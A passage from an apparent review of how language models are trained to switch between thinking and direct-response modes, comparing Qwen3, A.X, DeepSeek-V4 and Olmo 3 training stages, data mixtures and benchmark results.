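1. SFT on long reasoning traces, for which an earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote candidate responses.
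2. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 reasoning problems with verifiers.
3. "Thinking mode fusion", or SFT on a mixture of examples with and without traces.
4. Reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of general task.

In the third stage, a flag in the request specifies which mode the model should use. Examples for the non-thinking mode contain the same empty thinking block that the software adds to turn thinking off. Some training conversations switch modes several times, and the model learns to follow the latest flag.

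For the thinking examples, the researchers had the model answer problems from the first stage and kept only suitable responses. They used the model's own answers to protect the reasoning it had already learned, which fits the later evidence that training on a model's own text does less damage. The non-thinking examples covered a wider range of requests, including creative writing, role-play and translation.

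The fourth stage used three kinds of reward. Rules checked things like format, a language model compared some responses with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored open-ended responses. The table shows Qwen3-32B's scores after each of the last three stages. CounterFactQA is Alibaba's own test of whether a model detects a false premise in a question.

| Test | Stage 2, thinking | Stage 3, thinking | Stage 4, thinking | Stage 3, direct | Stage 4, direct |
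|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |

In thinking mode, the last two stages together raised scores by 7.0 points on Arena-Hard, 12.0 on IFEval and 17.7 on CounterFactQA, but lowered them by 2.4 points on AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench. The researchers suspect that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and they accepted the loss to make the model more versatile. The model also switched modes more reliably, and its score on an internal test of this rose from 88.7 to 98.9.

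Qwen3-32B scored 86.8 on Arena-Hard before the two general stages, slightly above DeepSeek-V3. This is weak evidence that reasoning training is nearly enough for chat, because the first stage used responses from QwQ-32B, which scores 89.5 on the same benchmark. Qwen3 may have learned much of its chat ability by imitating those responses. The table has no scores from before or after the first stage to test this. Many Arena-Hard prompts are also technical, so the score may not reflect chat ability more broadly.

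### Chat scores in the two modes

The same report gives chat results for both modes at every model size. Each cell shows the score without thinking, then with it.

| Model | Arena-Hard | Creative Writing v3 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.5 / 8.5 | 28.4 / 30.6 | 3.4 / 10.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.9 / 43.1 | 43.6 / 48.0 | 13.4 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2 / 76.6 | 53.6 / 61.1 | 25.0 / 73.8 |
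| Qwen3-8B | 79.6 / 85.8 | 64.5 / 75.0 | 29.1 / 76.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.3 / 91.7 | 73.1 / 80.3 | 31.7 / 79.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.8 / 93.8 | 78.3 / 81.0 | 31.0 / 81.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.1 / 95.6 | 80.4 / 84.6 | 40.1 / 85.7 |

Thinking raised creative writing scores by 2 to 11 points at every model size. On Arena-Hard, it helped the 4-billion-parameter model most and gave the largest model no advantage. It more than doubled the largest model's score in mathematics.

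The pattern could mean that larger models need less thinking to chat well, but there are other possible explanations. The two largest models had little room to improve on Arena-Hard. They also went through all four stages, while the smaller ones learned mainly by distillation from them. The two modes also used slightly different sampling settings, so small differences between them may not come from thinking.

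Thinking lowered scores on two tests. On an internal test of creative writing to a target length, Qwen3-32B scored 87.3 without thinking and 73.5 with it. On RULER, which tests how well models handle very long inputs, all six models tested scored 2 to 5 points lower with thinking on. Yang and colleagues suggest that reasoning traces interfere when a model only has to retrieve something. In Hy-MultiTurn's long conversations, by contrast, thinking greatly helped models recall early details. This may be because those tasks often required a model to recognize that an old detail mattered.

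### Does it matter which mode comes first?

The Qwen3 researchers published no comparison of different ways to mix the two modes. Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) ran a small comparison in *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-4B on 1,500 hard mathematics problems with long traces and between 375 and 6,000 grade-school problems with short solutions, using the long traces first, the short solutions first, or a mixture throughout.

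Averaged over all the proportions, order made almost no difference:

| Order | Accuracy with thinking | Accuracy without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Long traces first | 20.2% | 68.7% |
| Short solutions first | 20.8% | 69.2% |
| Mixed | 20.8% | 69.5% |

Differences of less than a point are too small to support the paper's preference for mixing, because each mode was tested on only 375 problems. Training on long traces first also gave both the lowest and the highest accuracy without thinking. Accuracy was 68.3% before training, and this order brought it to 64.0% with equal numbers of long traces and short solutions, and to 73.7% with four times as many short solutions as long traces.

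The proportions seem to matter somewhat more. With the same number of long traces, accuracy with thinking was 22.4% with the fewest short solutions and 19.9% with the most. Cao and colleagues see this as a conflict between the modes. But with equal numbers of long traces and short solutions, the thinking mode still did better than before training in all three orders, so the short solutions may only have reduced the gain from training.

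The study offers limited evidence about how developers should train a chat model, because it tested only mathematics and lightly retrained a model that already had both modes. Accuracy with thinking was also surprisingly low for a model that scores 73.8 on AIME 2024, so something in the set-up, such as a length limit, may have reduced it.

### One model or two?

Developers still disagree about whether to combine the modes, and Alibaba has changed its approach more than once. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that Alibaba's later Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 has no switch between modes. But according to documentation cited in *VEHBench* (2026), Qwen3-Max has both modes, with thinking off by default.

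Many models now have both a thinking mode and a direct-response mode. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested 25 model configurations with thinking on and off, from families including Claude, GPT, Kimi and Qwen. The two modes are often not fully separate. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that a two-mode model's direct responses were longer than an ordinary instruct model's and still contained reflective words.

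The A.X models from the South Korean company SK Telecom show one way to reduce such confusion. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes training separate instruct and reasoning versions, merging them, and then training the merged model on the same prompts answered both with and without reasoning. SK Telecom didn't train separate versions for the next model, A.X K2. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), long reasoning traces can dominate joint training and make a model reason even when instructed not to. When every prompt has both kinds of response, the topic doesn't indicate which mode to use, so the model has to follow the instruction. The responses with reasoning still contained about 13 times as many tokens as those without.

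DeepSeek also moved to a single model, but it trains specialist models separately. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialists for different subjects and levels of effort, each trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had combined skills in its previous model through a mixed stage of reinforcement learning, which it replaced with on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes its own responses and learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities on them.

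Alibaba had already used this method for the smaller Qwen3 models. In a test on Qwen3-8B limited to mathematics and code, distillation raised the AIME 2024 score to 74.4, while reinforcement learning raised it to 67.6 and took ten times as many processor-hours. The test did not measure whether distillation is also better for combining reasoning with chat.

For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek-V4 also scores responses itself against written criteria instead of using an ordinary reward model. Reinforcement learning trains it both to respond and to score responses. DeepSeek considers this more robust because the model can reason about a response before scoring it. However, self-scoring could make the model favour its own habits, which human ratings would help to detect.

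### Chat models train on mathematics too

The Allen Institute for AI, which develops Olmo 3, offers separate Think and Instruct models. Both learn from mixed rewards in a single stage of reinforcement learning. Programs check mathematics, code and precise instructions, and Qwen3-32B, with thinking off, scores chat responses from 0 to 1. *Olmo 3* lists the number of prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Think | Instruct |
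|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30,186 | 64,000 |
| Coding | 23,110 | 20,000 |
| Precise instructions | 30,186 | 38,000 |
| General chat | 21,387 | 49,950 |

Almost half of the training prompts for Olmo's Instruct model are mathematics or coding. A chat model may therefore have had plenty of training on checkable problems, and comparing it with the reasoning version doesn't show how such training affects chat. The two versions differ more in whether they learned to write long reasoning traces. The Instruct model also had more than twice as many chat prompts as the reasoning model, which could help explain why voters ranked it higher.

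The developers chose the mixture partly by training on one dataset at a time and checking the scores. They then used the 7-billion-parameter model's mixture for the 32-billion one, because testing every combination was impractical. Even from a fully open report like this one, readers can't tell how much chat performance would change with, say, half as much mathematics.

### Who decides how long to think?

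Many developers now let users choose how much a model reasons. In Qwen3, users can limit the length of the reasoning trace. When the model reaches the limit, the software inserts a sentence telling it to answer with the reasoning it has so far. Alibaba did not train the model to do this, but the model's scores in mathematics, coding and science rose smoothly as the limit increased. The small chat model that Bhaskar and colleagues trained handled unfinished traces much less well.

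DeepSeek-V4 has three reasoning settings: no thinking, high and maximum. During reinforcement learning, each setting has its own length penalty and context limit. The maximum setting also adds an instruction to examine every alternative and edge case. For a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that accuracy and output length rise steadily with the effort setting. Those results cover reasoning and agent tasks, so they don't show whether more effort improves a conversation.

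A model can also learn to decide for itself whether to reason. R1's training examples included simple greetings such as "hello" with no reasoning trace, although the finished model still overthought some easy questions. Cao and colleagues describe a more direct approach, AdaptThink, which trains a model to decide whether to reason based on a problem's difficulty.

Difficulty may be a poor guide to when a model should think in chat. Qwen3-235B did just as well without thinking on Arena-Hard's demanding technical prompts, but thinking raised its creative writing score by 4.2 points. A better test of automatic choice would let one model decide when to think across a broad set of everyday requests, then compare the results with always thinking and never thinking, using human ratings and counting the extra tokens.
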